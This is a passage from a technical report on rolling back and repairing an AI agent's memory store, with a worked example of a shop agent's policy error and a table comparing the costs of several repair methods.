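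The agent can keep working while it cannot write to its memory. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write and keeps a pointer to the version in use. To roll back, the software moves the pointer to an earlier snapshot, and the agent then reads only that snapshot. A user can request a rollback in ordinary language, and the software searches descriptions of past changes for the right version. The owner should confirm the version the software picks, because a vague request could match several.

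The last sound version is the one from before the error entered the store, which may be long before anyone noticed it. If the shop's agent misread the policy on 3 March and an employee noticed on 20 March, that version is 17 days old. At 40 new entries a day, going back to it hides about 680 entries, although only four are affected. The agent could use the old version while the owner traces the error, and save new findings in a separate queue. Once the four affected entries are repaired or withdrawn, the others can return.

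Restoring an old version also brings back anything people have since corrected or deleted, including private information a customer asked the shop to remove. The owner has to reapply those corrections and deletions before the agent uses the restored version.

### Costs and long-running tests

The costs are hard to compare because researchers measured them in different ways.

| Measure | Cost | What the test covered |
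|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing and selectively rebuilding descendants (Zhao and colleagues) | 57–76% of the cost of attempting every repair | Single changes to stores built from recorded tasks |
| Marking entries as outdated and checking questions for outdated assumptions (PACMI, Wang and colleagues) | 400 extra model calls for 100 updates and 300 questions, against 100 for simpler updating methods | Stores of six memories |
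| Rebuilding entries whenever their sources change (Xu and colleagues) | 3.6 times the tokens of searching the records without a store | Twelve simulated months |
| Recording which policies justify a decision (Salas) | 36 model calls against 30 | Five questions, three runs each |
| Error Book (Ming and colleagues) | Not reported separately | Wikis built from fixed collections, one with 5,825 pages |

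The largest burden may be the time people spend reviewing entries. At five minutes per entry, an audit of 149 entries takes more than 12 hours. Salas did not measure how long people would need to review MATRIX's records. Snapshots are a smaller burden because they need little storage. A store of 1,000 pages at 5 kilobytes each takes 5 megabytes, so 1,000 complete copies need 5 gigabytes, and version control that saves only the changes needs far less.

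The twelve-month simulation is the closest of these tests to a long-running store. It covered tracking and rebuilding, and measured the results with repeated questions. But software generated the records from templates, and the researchers followed each change for only eight weeks. None of the tests in the table involved a store that people relied on for months while an agent kept rewriting it.
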